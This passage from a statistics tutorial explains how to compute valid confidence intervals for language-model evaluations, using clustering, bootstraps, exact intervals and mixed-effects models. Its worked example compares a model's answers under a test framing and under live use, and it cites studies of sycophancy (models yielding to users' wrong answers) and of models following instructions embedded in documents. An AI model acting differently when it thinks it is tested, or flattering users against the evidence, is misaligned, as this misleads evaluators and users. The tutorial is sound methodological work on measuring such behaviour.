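4. Repeat this several thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the ends of the interval.

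If the program later groups outputs by trace, the new identifiers prevent it from merging two copies of a trace into one and giving that trace too little weight. Burnat and Davidson assigned new identifiers when they resampled 20 items with 84 outputs each.

A common mistake is to resample the 300 outputs individually, which reproduces the incorrect pooled standard error of 5.5 points. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use long-term memories, resamples whole prompts for this reason. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does the same, except for one result where only the overall rate for 670 outputs had survived, not the individual verdicts. For that result, it calculated the interval as if there were 52 observations, one per prompt. Storing every output with its trace identifier makes it possible to resample whole traces later.

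Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average. The example supports this, since the program would use thousands of draws to approximate a standard error that takes one line to calculate. The bootstrap is more useful when the standard error has no convenient formula, as with the median effect across traces or a model's place in a ranking. Zhou and colleagues used it for rankings and found that the 95% interval for rank covered two to four positions for every model but one.

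### Resampling the runs as well

After drawing a trace, many programs add a second stage, in which they draw five runs with replacement from the trace's five runs under each framing. This two-stage, or hierarchical, bootstrap counts the run noise twice, though it looks more thorough because it resamples both traces and runs, the experiment's two sources of chance.

Trace 3 had one yes in five under live use, and another five runs might have given none or two. That luck is already part of the trace's observed difference. When the program draws whole traces, the spread among their differences therefore contains run noise along with real differences in the effect. Redrawing the runs adds a second helping. The extra variance is

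(w₀ + w₁)(R − 1) / (R²T),

where the factor (R − 1)/R appears because five observed runs vary a little less among themselves than the underlying chances imply.

| What the program redraws | Standard error in the example | Correct value for |
|---|---|---|
| Whole traces | 6.8 points | The population of traces |
| Traces, then runs | 7.7 points | Neither estimand |
| Runs only, within each trace and framing | 3.6 points | These 30 traces, nearly (4.0) |
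| Individual outputs | 5.5 points | Neither estimand |

(The first two figures leave out the factor (T − 1)/T, which would lower each by about 0.1 points.)

*Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler* (2021) uses the example of students in schools to explain when each one-stage version is appropriate. Resampling only schools suits a study that chose schools at random and observed every student in them, while resampling only students suits one with fixed schools and a random sample of students in each. The second case corresponds to the fixed-trace estimand, and multiplying its standard error by √(R/(R − 1)) raises the 3.6 points in the table to the correct 4.0.

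The second stage makes no difference with one run per trace, because the same run is always drawn. It also makes little difference when run noise is a small part of the total. With 20 runs per trace instead of five, the two-stage standard error in the example would be only 5% too large. If the framing had the same effect on every trace, the two-stage standard error would be 34% too large with five runs per trace, and the excess would approach 41% as the number of runs increased.

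Zhou and colleagues' results fit this. Their two-stage bootstrap gave intervals for new problems that were a median 2.05 times as wide as pooled ones, while the design effect predicts a factor of 1.99. Counting run noise twice would raise the prediction to about 2.04, so it probably explains most of the gap.

*Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (2023) recommends the cluster bootstrap because the second stage of a two-stage bootstrap can draw the same observation twice. These repeats make members of a cluster look more alike than they are, which inflates the estimated intraclass correlation, especially in small clusters.

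But simulations by Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, seem to favour the two-stage method in some cases. Anglin simulated a text classifier applied to several texts from each person, with accuracy that averaged 90% but varied between people. Anglin measured coverage, the proportion of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the true value. With about 30 texts per person, a cluster bootstrap never reached 95% coverage and fell below 90% with fewer than 20 people. An interval calculated without accounting for the grouping of texts by person had only about 65% coverage.

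Anglin also tried versions of both bootstraps that add one artificial person with one success and one failure, to steady the results when rates are high. With 20 people and 30 texts each, coverage was 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for the two-stage bootstrap. With about three texts per person, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was close to 95%, and the two-stage intervals were wider than necessary. Anglin therefore recommends the cluster bootstrap when each person contributes few texts. When each person contributes more, Anglin recommends a formula adjusted for clustering where one exists, and the two-stage bootstrap otherwise.

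This doesn't contradict the argument about double counting. With Anglin's settings, the second stage should widen an interval by about 22% for three texts per person and 10% for 30. But a percentile interval from 20 clusters lacks both the T/(T − 1) correction and the larger t multiplier, so it would have to be about 10% wider to match a t interval. The two errors therefore happen to cancel with 30 texts per person.

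The same thing happens on a smaller scale with 30 traces. The t interval extends 13.9 points either side of the estimate. The percentile interval from whole traces extends about 13.1 and the two-stage one about 14.8, so each is off by a similar amount in opposite directions. It is safer to correct the shortfall directly. Take the standard deviation of the bootstrap estimates from whole traces, multiply it by √(T/(T − 1)), and use the t multiplier. For a simple average this gives the first method's interval again. (Very few traces cause further problems, which the next section takes up.)

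*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) applies the hierarchical bootstrap to agent testing as well. It introduces a benchmark of 15 imitation phone apps. Each app has several scenarios, such as sending a payment, and each scenario has many configurations of data and appearance. An agent attempts each configuration several times. In a simulation based on the paper's real results, resampling only the attempts gave intervals with 17% coverage. Resampling configurations as well raised coverage to 56%, and resampling scenarios too raised it to 95%.

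The jump at the last step matters most because success rates varied far more between scenarios than at any level below. Within an app, scenario success rates had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, and the simulation had 81 attempts per scenario, so counting the noise of individual attempts more than once had little effect. The comparison does not show that every stage is necessary, because it never tests resampling scenarios alone.

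Another simulation by D'Oro and colleagues shows that resampling at too many stages makes intervals wider than necessary. Under what they call homogeneous conditions, resampling scenarios and attempts gave intervals 2.4 points wide that contained the true value every time. These were already wider than 95% intervals need to be, and also resampling configurations widened them to 6.1 points.

### Choosing the cluster

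The cluster should be the highest level at which the units were drawn independently. If the researcher picked 30 traces separately, the cluster is the trace. If the researcher picked ten scenarios and then took three traces from each, the cluster is the scenario, even though the experiment has 30 traces.

In the earlier version of the example with ten scenarios, the standard error was 8.1 points. The researcher can estimate it by averaging the differences within each scenario and applying the first method to the ten averages. The t multiplier for ten clusters is 2.262, so the interval becomes 30 ± 18 points. The researcher doesn't need to correct for traces as well, because a scenario's average already contains the variation among its traces and runs. *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* likewise suggests resampling only the top level when the data have three levels.

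Levels that the researcher regards as fixed don't count as "independent draws". D'Oro and colleagues never resampled their 15 apps, because they had selected the apps deliberately and wanted each to count equally. Their intervals therefore apply to new scenarios within those 15 apps. In a framing experiment on a fixed set of scenarios, the researcher would likewise keep every scenario in each resample and draw traces within each scenario.

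The choice of clusters can change a conclusion. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark, into their 14 subjects. Clustering by subject changed the conclusion about whether the benchmark had enough questions to separate some neighbouring models in the top ten. Clustering gives the stricter result, which is appropriate for a claim about subjects in general but not for a claim about only these 14.

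The right level of clustering depends on where the items came from, which may not be obvious from a file of results. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked 25 judge models to evaluate 880 items under two wordings of the same instruction. They measured how often a judge's verdict stayed the same across wordings, and subtracted how often it stayed the same when they repeated an identical prompt. For their main intervals, they resampled items and kept all the outputs for each item together.

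The items share sources, however. The 250 items about the relevance of search results come from 50 topics, and the 250 about the coherence of summaries come from 92 documents. In the other two tasks, the 250 factual statements come from 125 records and the 130 pairs of responses come from 68 questions. Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated the analysis, clustering by source. No interval widened by more than 0.2 percentage points, and no conclusion changed.

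An earlier version of that check was wrong because the script inferred sources from item names. For the factual statements and the response pairs, this gave each item its own source, so the intervals labelled as clustered by source were actually clustered by item, and their agreement with the main intervals was uninformative. The corrected script reads the source from a recorded field and stops with an error if that field is unusable.

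Claims about judges in general require clustering the *JudgeSense* results by vendor, because models from one vendor share training data and methods. The 25 judges came from eight vendors, one of which supplied seven. When the judges were treated as independent, all four tasks showed a loss of agreement above 2 points, the smallest loss that Bellibatlu and colleagues counted as meaningful. With vendors as clusters, the standard errors were 1.37 to 1.63 times as large and only two tasks still cleared that threshold, although clustering had made no difference to another question about the same data.

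In a benchmark of research ideas from *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), four models each wrote a proposal from the same four papers, and a judge compared all six pairs of proposals. The 200 groups of papers gave 1,200 comparisons, but the six in each group are not independent because they reuse the same four proposals. Resampling the groups instead of the comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%. The models ranked in the same order in all 10,000 resamples with either method, because the gaps between them were large.

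One experiment can need different clusters for different analyses. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) resamples 29 base tasks in one analysis, where several versions of a task share its content, and 24 source tables in another, where 154 items share the tables. When it isn't clear which level to use, running the analysis at both requires no new model calls. If the higher level gives a clearly wider interval and still has a reasonable number of clusters, its interval is the one to report.

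### Keeping the pairs together

Every bootstrap resample has to keep a trace's results under the two framings together. If a program draws 30 traces for the test framing and separately draws 30 for live use, trace 1 might appear three times under the test framing and never under live use. The bootstrap then gives the standard error of the unpaired design, 9.3 points instead of 6.8. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares direct prompts with prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, and avoids this problem by resampling each case with its results under both.

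The same loss occurs when someone calculates a separate interval for each framing and checks whether the two overlap. In the example, the intervals are about 17% to 43% for the live-use rate and 46% to 74% for the test rate. They don't overlap, and the framing effect is significant. If the test rate had been 50%, with the standard errors unchanged, its interval would be 36% to 64% and would overlap the live-use interval by 7 points. But the paired interval for the difference would be 6 to 34 points, which still excludes zero.

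The two intervals overlap unless the rates differ by more than the sum of the half-widths, which is 27 points here. A valid test of the difference has a lower threshold, which is 19 points for unrelated groups, because their errors combine as the square root of the sum of squares, and 14 points with pairing. An observed effect between 14 and 27 points would therefore be significant in a paired test but look inconclusive on a chart with two separate intervals. If correct 95% intervals for the two rates do not overlap, however, the difference is significant.

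D'Oro and colleagues concluded from broadly overlapping intervals that the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro was not statistically meaningful. They may be right, but both models attempted the same scenarios, so an interval for the paired difference would have tested this directly. Paired comparisons are often inconclusive too. In Zhou and colleagues' ranking of 16 models, a paired cluster bootstrap could not distinguish between the models in 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models.

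Readers of a published experiment can recover the paired standard error from the separate ones if they know the correlation r between the two sets of trace averages. Miller gives the formula

SE_paired = √( SE₀² + SE₁² − 2r × SE₀ × SE₁ )

and recommends publishing r for this reason. In the example the separate standard errors are 6.2 and 6.9 points and r is 0.47, which gives 6.8 points again.

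## Intervals when traces are few or rates are near 0 or 100%

A t interval on the trace differences is usually accurate enough with 30 traces and rates of 30% and 60%, but it may not be with five traces or with a model that almost always gives the same answer. The methods in the previous section rely on the average of many independent values being approximately normally distributed, even if the values themselves are not (the central limit theorem). This approximation can be poor in a small experiment.

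### Why large-sample intervals fail

With few traces, the standard error is a rough estimate. If there are five traces and their differences are normally distributed, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate contains the true effect 88% of the time instead of 95%. If the program also omits the factor T/(T − 1), as the basic clustered formula does, coverage is 85%. Five differences are sometimes close together by luck, which makes the interval far too narrow, and extra runs on the same five traces don't prevent this.

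Rates near 0 or 100% cause a different problem, because the usual interval can extend beyond those limits. If one of 30 traces gives a yes, with one run each, the interval is 3% ± 6 percentage points, which includes negative rates. Its upper limit is also too low, because a sample with unusually few yeses gives both a low estimate and a small standard error. The interval is therefore narrowest when the estimate is furthest below the true rate.

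When all the outputs are identical, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% or from 100% to 100%. If the true rate of yes outputs is 5%, 21% of experiments with 30 independent outputs contain no yes. The bootstrap gives the same zero-width interval, because every resample of identical outputs is identical too.

### Simulations and Bayesian intervals

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how much this matters for tests of language models by simulating tests with known success rates. They drew 100 rates evenly between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in all. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

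Intervals based on the central limit theorem and bootstrap intervals both had less than their nominal coverage at every sample size. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals had only 92.5% coverage. That shortfall is modest, but it is an average over all the true rates, and it is larger near 0 and 100%. Bowyer and colleagues also calculated intervals for real models on a tool-use test with 20 questions, and some of these had zero width or extended past 100%.

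Their main alternative is a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before the data arrive, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. If every rate is equally plausible beforehand, the posterior after k successes in n independent outputs is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. Its 2.5% and 97.5% points are the ends of the 95% interval. For 20 successes in 20 attempts, the interval is 84% to 99.9%.

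For clustered data, Bowyer and colleagues add a level. Applied to five runs on each of several traces under one framing, the method works as follows:

1. Draw an overall rate θ evenly between 0 and 1, and a concentration d from a gamma distribution with an average of 1. The chances p_t on individual traces follow a beta distribution with mean θ, and they are closer together when d is large. The intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + d).
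2. Repeat this to get 10,000 pairs of θ and d.
3. Weight each pair by the probability it gives to the observed number of yeses on every trace.
4. Resample the pairs in proportion to their weights, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of θ.

In the simulations with clustered questions, only this method had the right coverage at every size. Intervals based on Miller's clustered standard errors covered the true value too rarely when there were few questions.

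Another version handles two models that each answer the same questions once. It represents each pair of answers by two correlated normal variables, counts an answer as a success when its variable is positive, and estimates the two success rates and the correlation. The prior gives more weight to positive correlations because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another.

The main simulations favored the Bayesian intervals because they drew the true rates from the same distributions that the Bayesian models assumed. Under that condition, a Bayesian interval is mathematically guaranteed to have exactly its stated coverage on average. Further simulations in which the two distributions differed, for example with true rates concentrated near 17% or 83%, are more informative. For independent questions, the Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, but this error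 shrank as the data accumulated. Their coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the standard intervals.

Neither extension fully fits the invented experiment, because the clustered version handles repeated runs but only one rate, and the paired version handles two conditions but only one output in each. A mixed-effects model can handle both repeated runs and two conditions.

### Wilson and Bonett–Price intervals

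Simple formulas can do about as well as the Bayesian methods when each trace has one run. The Wilson interval for a single rate dates from 1927. With k yeses in n independent outputs, p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96, it is

( p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

The usual interval uses a standard error calculated from the observed rate. The Wilson interval contains every true rate p for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p. This moves the centre towards 50% and keeps the ends between 0 and 100%. For one yes in 30 the interval is 0.6% to 16.7%, and for 20 successes in 20 attempts it is 84% to 100%.

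For a paired difference, Bonett and Price (2012), in *Adjusted Wald Confidence Interval for a Difference of Binomial Proportions*, proposed a similarly small change to the standard formula. Suppose n traces have one run under each framing. Let b be the number of traces with a yes only under the test framing, and c the number with a yes only under live use. Add one to each count and two to the total:

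p₁ = (b + 1)/(n + 2), p₂ = (c + 1)/(n + 2).

The interval is then

p₁ − p₂ ± z √( (p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / (n + 2) ).

Traces with the same answer under both framings count only towards n. If the invented experiment had one run per trace and framing, a typical result would be b = 11 and c = 2, a difference of 30 points. The Bonett–Price interval is then 6 to 50 points, and the standard formula with 1.96 gives 9 to 51. If no trace changed its answer, the standard formula would give an interval of zero width, while Bonett–Price would give −9 to 9 points.

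*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) provides the evidence for using these formulas in tests of language models. It presents evalstats, a Python package that chooses an interval to suit the data and can correct for a grader model's errors. To decide which intervals the package should choose, Arawjo simulated tests with 15 to 100 items. Pass rates for a single model ranged from 2% to 98%, and the paired comparisons included very lopsided ones, such as one model passing 52% of the items and the other passing none.

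| Items | Bootstrap, one rate | Wilson, one rate | Bootstrap, paired difference | Bonett–Price, paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.4% | 95.6% | 62.9% | 99.2% |
| 30 | 79.7% | 95.9% | 76.4% | 98.3% |
| 50 | 87.8% | 95.2% | 82.8% | 97.5% |
| 100 | 91.4% | 94.6% | 88.6% | 96.7% |

These are average coverages of nominal 95% intervals for yes/no outcomes. Bootstrap intervals covered the true value less than 95% of the time in nearly every setting, including on most numerical scores, and Arawjo advises against them for fewer than 100 items. The smooth bootstrap was the exception, reaching 95% on ratings and continuous scores, but its intervals were wider than necessary. For yes/no data, evalstats uses the Wilson interval for a single rate and the Bonett–Price interval for a paired difference. The lowest coverage in any simulated setting was 90.8% for Wilson and 91.7% for Bonett–Price.

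The bootstrap failed partly because the simulations included extreme cases. When Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results, the bootstrap's coverage for paired differences was 83.0% with 15 items, 91.0% with 30 and 95.5% with 100. So for experiments with moderate rates and around 100 traces, the choice of interval matters much less than the table implies.

Bonett–Price's coverage is above 95%, so its intervals are wider than they need to be. In the simulations, it detected true differences 20% of the time, compared with 24% for the paired method of Bowyer and colleagues. Arawjo still prefers Bonett–Price because its worst-case coverage is better, it rarely gives false positives, and it is much faster. The Bayesian method also deteriorated beyond about 125 items, probably because, with more data, only a handful of the 10,000 random draws fit well enough to receive any weight.

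### Why these formulas don't apply to pooled runs

The simulations that support these recommendations had one output per item and condition. The evalstats package includes versions of both intervals for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves their validation to future work.

The Wilson formula assumes independent observations, so it gives too narrow an interval if a researcher enters all 150 live-use outputs of the invented experiment. With k = 45 and n = 150, the interval is 23% to 38%. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect approximately corrects this, reducing n to 55 and widening the interval to 20% to 43%. But the design effect is itself an estimate, and it is least reliable when traces are few or yeses are rare.

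Pooling makes even less sense for the Bonett–Price interval. Its counts b and c require matched pairs, but any matching of runs is arbitrary. A different matching would change b and c, and therefore the interval, even though the data were the same.

When each trace has several runs, the t interval on trace differences is usually still the better choice. An average of five yes/no outputs can take only six values, so it resembles a five-point rating. For the average of such ratings, the t interval had about 95% coverage at every sample size Arawjo tested. It did badly when scores clustered at one end of the scale, as trace averages do when nearly every trace gives 0 of 5 or nearly every trace gives 5 of 5.

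### Corrections for few clusters

The simplest correction for a small number of traces is to use the t multiplier, which rises to 2.78 for five traces. With the variances of the invented experiment, the interval would be 30 ± 27 points for ten traces and 30 ± 46 points for five. Bowyer and colleagues object that t intervals can be too wide to be useful, with some wider than 100 points. That happened in their smallest samples, where any method that makes weak assumptions gives a wide interval. With 30 traces, the t multiplier widens the interval by only 4%.

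Regressions need a further correction, called CR2. Clustered standard errors use residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted values, and these are smaller on average than the true errors because the regression is fitted to the same data. CR2 enlarges each cluster's residuals by the amount that would remove this bias if the errors were independent and equally variable. Analysts usually combine it with a t multiplier whose degrees of freedom depend on how evenly the data are spread across clusters. If every trace has the same number of runs under both framings, CR2 multiplies the variance by T/(T − 1), so the result matches the t interval on trace differences. CR2 is more useful when a few traces have most of the runs, or when the regression includes other variables.

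The wild cluster bootstrap takes a different approach. Instead of redrawing traces, it keeps them all and changes their residuals:

1. Fit the regression with the framing effect set to zero.
2. For each trace, toss a coin. On heads, reverse the sign of all that trace's residuals.
3. Add the residuals back to the fitted values, run the full regression on the new data and record the t statistic for the framing effect.
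4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the proportion of t statistics at least as far from zero as the real one.

Qiu notes that these corrections help but still depend on the clusters in the sample. In Qiu's tests on 100 mathematics problems, resampling whole templates gave 97% coverage with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. On 40 programming tasks, resampling whole code repositories gave 91% coverage with 8 repositories, 53% with 2 and 0% with 1. If every task comes from one repository, no formula can estimate how much repositories differ from one another.

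When an experiment has too few traces to estimate how much the effect varies between them, earlier data can sometimes supply the estimate. Qiu estimated the intraclass correlation from other questions or other systems' results, and widened the pooled intervals by the square root of the resulting design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98%, even with a single repository. A researcher with only a few traces could likewise take the effect variance τ² from a larger experiment on similar material. This assumes that the variance is similar in both experiments, which is uncertain, since the correlation within repositories varied about tenfold among the systems Qiu examined.

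### Sign-flip tests

A sign-flip test needs no standard error and no normal distribution. If the framing makes no difference on any trace, then the labels "test" and "live use" are interchangeable, and a difference of +60 points on a trace was just as likely to be −60. The test compares the observed average with all the averages that other combinations of signs would have produced:

1. Calculate the difference d_t for each trace, and the average of the differences.
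2. Go through all 2^T ways of giving each difference a plus or a minus sign, and calculate the average each time. For 30 traces there are over a billion, so a program uses a random sample of them.
3. The two-sided p-value is the proportion of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

In a framing experiment with equal numbers of runs, the wild cluster bootstrap described above amounts to the same test.

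The number of traces limits how small the p-value can be. With five traces, the differences have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of signs. Even when all five differences point the same way, two combinations are at least as extreme as the result, namely the observed one and its mirror image. The p-value therefore cannot be below 2/32 = 0.0625, however large the effect and however many runs each trace has. With six traces the minimum is 2/64, or 0.031. A significant result at the 5% level therefore requires at least six traces, and with exactly six, all the differences must point the same way.

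Traces with a difference of zero don't count towards this minimum, because reversing the sign of zero changes nothing. If 25 of 30 traces gave the same answer in all ten runs, like traces 1 and 2 in the earlier table, the test has only five nonzero differences and can't reach significance.

A t test has no such limit. Five differences of 40, 60, 60, 60 and 80 points give a 95% t interval of 42 to 78 points and a p-value below 0.001. The extra certainty comes from assuming that the differences are normally distributed, and five differences are too few to confirm that.

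The limit also depends on whether the claim is about only these traces. If it is, the researcher can shuffle the framing labels among each trace's ten outputs, since without a framing effect any five of the ten could equally have been the test runs. Each trace has 252 possible splits. A single trace with five yeses under the test framing and none under live use gives a p-value of 2/252, or 0.008. This is good evidence that the framing matters on that trace, but not that it matters on others.

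A sign-flip test can also produce an interval. The researcher subtracts a candidate effect, such as 10 points, from every difference and repeats the test. The 95% interval contains every candidate that the test does not reject at the 5% level. This method assumes that the true differences are spread symmetrically around their average. That may not hold when a framing has a large effect on a few traces and none on the rest. With five traces, the test cannot reject any candidate at the 5% level, so the interval covers the whole range from −100 to 100 points.

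### When the interval and the test disagree

A bootstrap interval can exclude zero when a sign-flip test on the same data is not significant. In *The Organization of Inference*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) studied whether coding agents do better if they plan before starting work. Their experiment had the same structure as a framing experiment, with 40 tasks, two models and three runs per model under each condition. In one comparison, the planning stage couldn't see the problem description, and each attempt had a limit of 24,000 tokens. Agents succeeded in 51.2% of attempts with planning and 59.6% without it, a difference of −8.3 points. Bootstrapping over tasks gave a 95% interval of −15.8 to −0.8 points, but the sign-flip test gave p = 0.056.

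The small number of tasks doesn't explain this disagreement, because adding the t multiplier and the factor T/(T − 1) widens the interval only to about −16.2 to −0.5, which still excludes zero. The disagreement probably arises partly because each task's difference is a multiple of one sixth. Many combinations of signs therefore give exactly the observed average, and the test counts every tie as evidence for no effect. Zhang and colleagues reasonably describe the result as sensitive to the method. With a limit of 12,000 tokens, the difference was −23.3 points and was significant by both methods.

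The number of clusters matters more in *IBBench-Light* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models follow instructions inside a document only when the user asks them to. Its 144 pairs of prompts are variations on just 12 base tasks. One model's success rate on the pairs was 25.7 percentage points higher than another's. Resampling base tasks gave an interval of 3.5 to 46.5 points, which excludes zero, but the sign-flip test gave p = 0.0586. The corrections for few clusters lower the bottom of the interval to about 0.5 points, which removes most of the conflict. The models also tied on two base tasks, so the sign-flip test used only ten nonzero differences.

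Results this close to the threshold are weak evidence whichever side they fall on. Researchers should choose the method before seeing the data, because trying both and reporting the significant one produces too many false positives.

### When no output is a yes

Suppose the model answers yes under live use in none of the 150 outputs from 30 traces. The estimated rate and its estimated standard error are both zero, but the true rate could easily be higher. The usual solution is to set the upper limit at the highest rate that would still give no yeses at least 5% of the time.

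If outputs are independent and each has probability p of being a yes, the chance that none of n outputs is a yes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% with n = 150 gives a 95% upper bound on p of 2.0%. A common shortcut for this bound is 3/n. If the trace fully determines the answer, so that all five runs of each trace agree, the 150 outputs count as only 30 independent observations, and the bound rises to 9.5%.

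These are one-sided 95% bounds. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, and its upper ends are 2.4% and 11.6%. Bowyer and colleagues describe this interval as exact but often wider than necessary.

We can't tell from the data which bound is closer to the truth for new traces, because estimating the intraclass correlation requires some variation and all 150 answers are identical. Using a value from other data gives an intermediate bound. For example, the bound is about 5% with the design effect from the original live-use data. The clustered model of Bowyer and colleagues would also give an intermediate bound, but that bound would depend heavily on the prior for the concentration d.

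The 9.5% bound is valid for the population of traces without any assumption about the correlation, because the first run on each trace gives 30 independent outputs, none of which was a yes. The 2.0% bound is valid for the average rate on these 30 traces, because the runs are independent once the traces are fixed. It does not apply to each trace separately, since five runs without a yes are compatible with a rate as high as 45%.

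Setting a 2% bound for the population without assumptions about the correlation would take about 150 traces, and one run on each would be enough.

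## Mixed-effects models for framing effects

The methods so far reduce each trace to one difference and use the spread of those differences. That works well when every trace has the same number of runs and only the framing varies. In many experiments, however, some runs fail, traces differ in length, or several models read the same traces. A mixed-effects model handles all of this in one regression on the individual outputs. Its fixed effects are the same for the whole population, while its random effects differ from trace to trace and follow a distribution whose variance the regression estimates.

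### Building the model

The outcome is yes or no, so the regression models the logarithm of the odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4. The natural logarithm of the odds, written logit(p), can take any value, so no combination of effects can produce a probability below 0% or above 100%.

The simplest logistic regression has only a fixed effect for framing:

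logit(p_tf) = β₀ + β₁x_f,

where x_f is 0 for live use and 1 for the test framing. The quantity e^β₁ is the odds ratio, the factor by which the test framing multiplies the odds of a yes. This version treats all 300 outputs as independent.

The next step is to give each trace its own baseline, called a random intercept. Its value u_t comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ_u²:

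logit(p_tf) = β₀ + β₁x_f + u_t.

In lme4, a widely used package for the R programming language, the command is

`glmer(yes ~ framing + (1 | trace), family = binomial, data = outputs)`

The third version also gives each trace its own framing effect, called a random slope:

logit(p_tf) = β₀ + β₁x_f + u_t + v_t x_f.

Here v_t is the amount by which the framing effect on trace t differs from β₁. It has its own variance σ_v², and the regression also estimates its correlation with u_t. The command becomes

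`glmer(yes ~ framing + (1 + framing | trace), family = binomial, data = outputs)`

For the invented experiment, values of β₀ = −1.5, β₁ = 2.3, σ_u = 2.3 and σ_v = 2.1, with a correlation of about −0.24, closely reproduce the rates and variances used so far. With these values, a trace with average random effects has an 18% chance of a yes under live use and a 69% chance under the test framing. If a trace's slope is one standard deviation below average, the test framing raises its log-odds of a yes by only 0.2.

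With equal numbers of runs, using a mixed model changes little. A linear version of the third model, fitted to the 0s and 1s, gives the same estimate and standard error as the trace differences, provided the estimated slope variance is above zero. The results differ when the numbers of runs are unequal. In the earlier example of two traces with 20 and 5 runs per framing, weighting every output equally gave 12 points and weighting every trace equally gave 30. A mixed model would give roughly 25, because it gives the trace with 20 runs more weight, but less than four times as much, since those runs all come from one trace.

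### Leaving out the random slope

Without v_t, the model assumes that the framing shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every trace. (The shift in percentage points can still vary, because traces near 50% move furthest.) If the log-odds shifts actually differ between traces, the regression treats those differences as run noise. The standard error is then too small, because it is calculated as if the differences averaged out over 300 outputs, when they average out over only 30 traces.

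The linear version shows by how much. With only a random intercept, the estimated framing effect appears to have variance

(w₀ + w₁)/(TR) + τ²/(T(2R − 1)),

while the correct variance has τ²/T as its second term. With five runs, the model counts one ninth of the effect variance. In the invented experiment, this gives a standard error of 4.4 points instead of 6.8 and an interval of about 21 to 39 points. That is narrower than the interval from pooling all the outputs, even though the analysis appears to account for traces. If the framing had no average effect but the variances were the same, this model would report a significant effect in about 20% of experiments instead of 5%.

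With one run per trace and framing, 2R − 1 equals 1 and the omission does no harm. With more runs, the intercept-only model increasingly understates the standard error. At 20 runs, it would give 2.2 points when the correct value is 5.8. Its standard error is close to the one for a claim about these 30 traces alone, but researchers who add a random effect for traces seldom intend such a claim.

Published work on language models often omits the random slope. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) ran the same prompts repeatedly under different modality and search settings, but the only random effect in each regression was an intercept for the prompt. Its confidence intervals for the effects of those settings are too narrow if the effects vary a lot from prompt to prompt.

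*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) also used a random intercept per item, in a regression covering 13,548 outputs on 388 items. The paper studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user against the evidence, in five models that reason about images. The user put forward a wrong answer in one of five ways, such as stating it flatly, claiming authority or saying that other people agreed.

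One of their findings is that an appeal to authority produced more sycophantic reasoning than an appeal to social consensus when the pressure came with the question, with an odds ratio of 1.47 and an interval of 1.09 to 1.97. An interval 30% wider on the log scale would include 1, the odds ratio for no difference. Whether a random slope would widen it that much depends on how differently the items respond, which the published model doesn't estimate. Islam and colleagues calculated intervals for the rates by resampling whole items. Applying the same bootstrap to the contrast between authority and consensus would show whether its interval still excludes 1, without a more complex regression.

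### How many random effects to include

Psycholinguists have argued about random slopes for over a decade. Their experiments have the same structure as framing experiments, with people and sentences in place of traces. In *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) recommend the "maximal" model, which includes every random effect that the design allows. They argue that valid inference requires a random slope for each effect of interest that varies within a person or item. They also found in simulations that this model was better for generalizing to new people and items.

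Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues replied in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015). They accept that ignoring real slopes can produce too many false positives, but argue that estimating slopes the data can't support reduces power. They simulated reading-time experiments with 50 people, 20 items and two conditions. The results below are from simulations where the condition had the same effect on every person and item.

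| Model | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal | 3.0% | 36.4% |
| Random intercepts only | 5.1% | 45.5% |

The maximal model was too conservative here, with a false-positive rate below the intended 5%, and it had 9 points less power. Barr and colleagues had found a similar loss of power in a similar simulation and considered it negligible.

Matuschek and colleagues recommend starting with the maximal model and removing random effects one at a time until a further removal makes the fit significantly worse. They used a significance threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.05 to keep more random effects. When slopes were small but real, the selected models had more power than the maximal model and a similar worst-case false-positive rate. The advantage held over a wider range of slope sizes in a smaller experiment with 30 people and 10 items.

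This argument remains unsettled, and *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of how listeners understand accented speech, still describes the maximal and data-driven approaches as the two predominant philosophies. Many researchers compromise between them. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of infant learning across many laboratories, began with a nearly maximal model and, when the software could not reach a stable solution, removed the theoretically less important random effects until it could.

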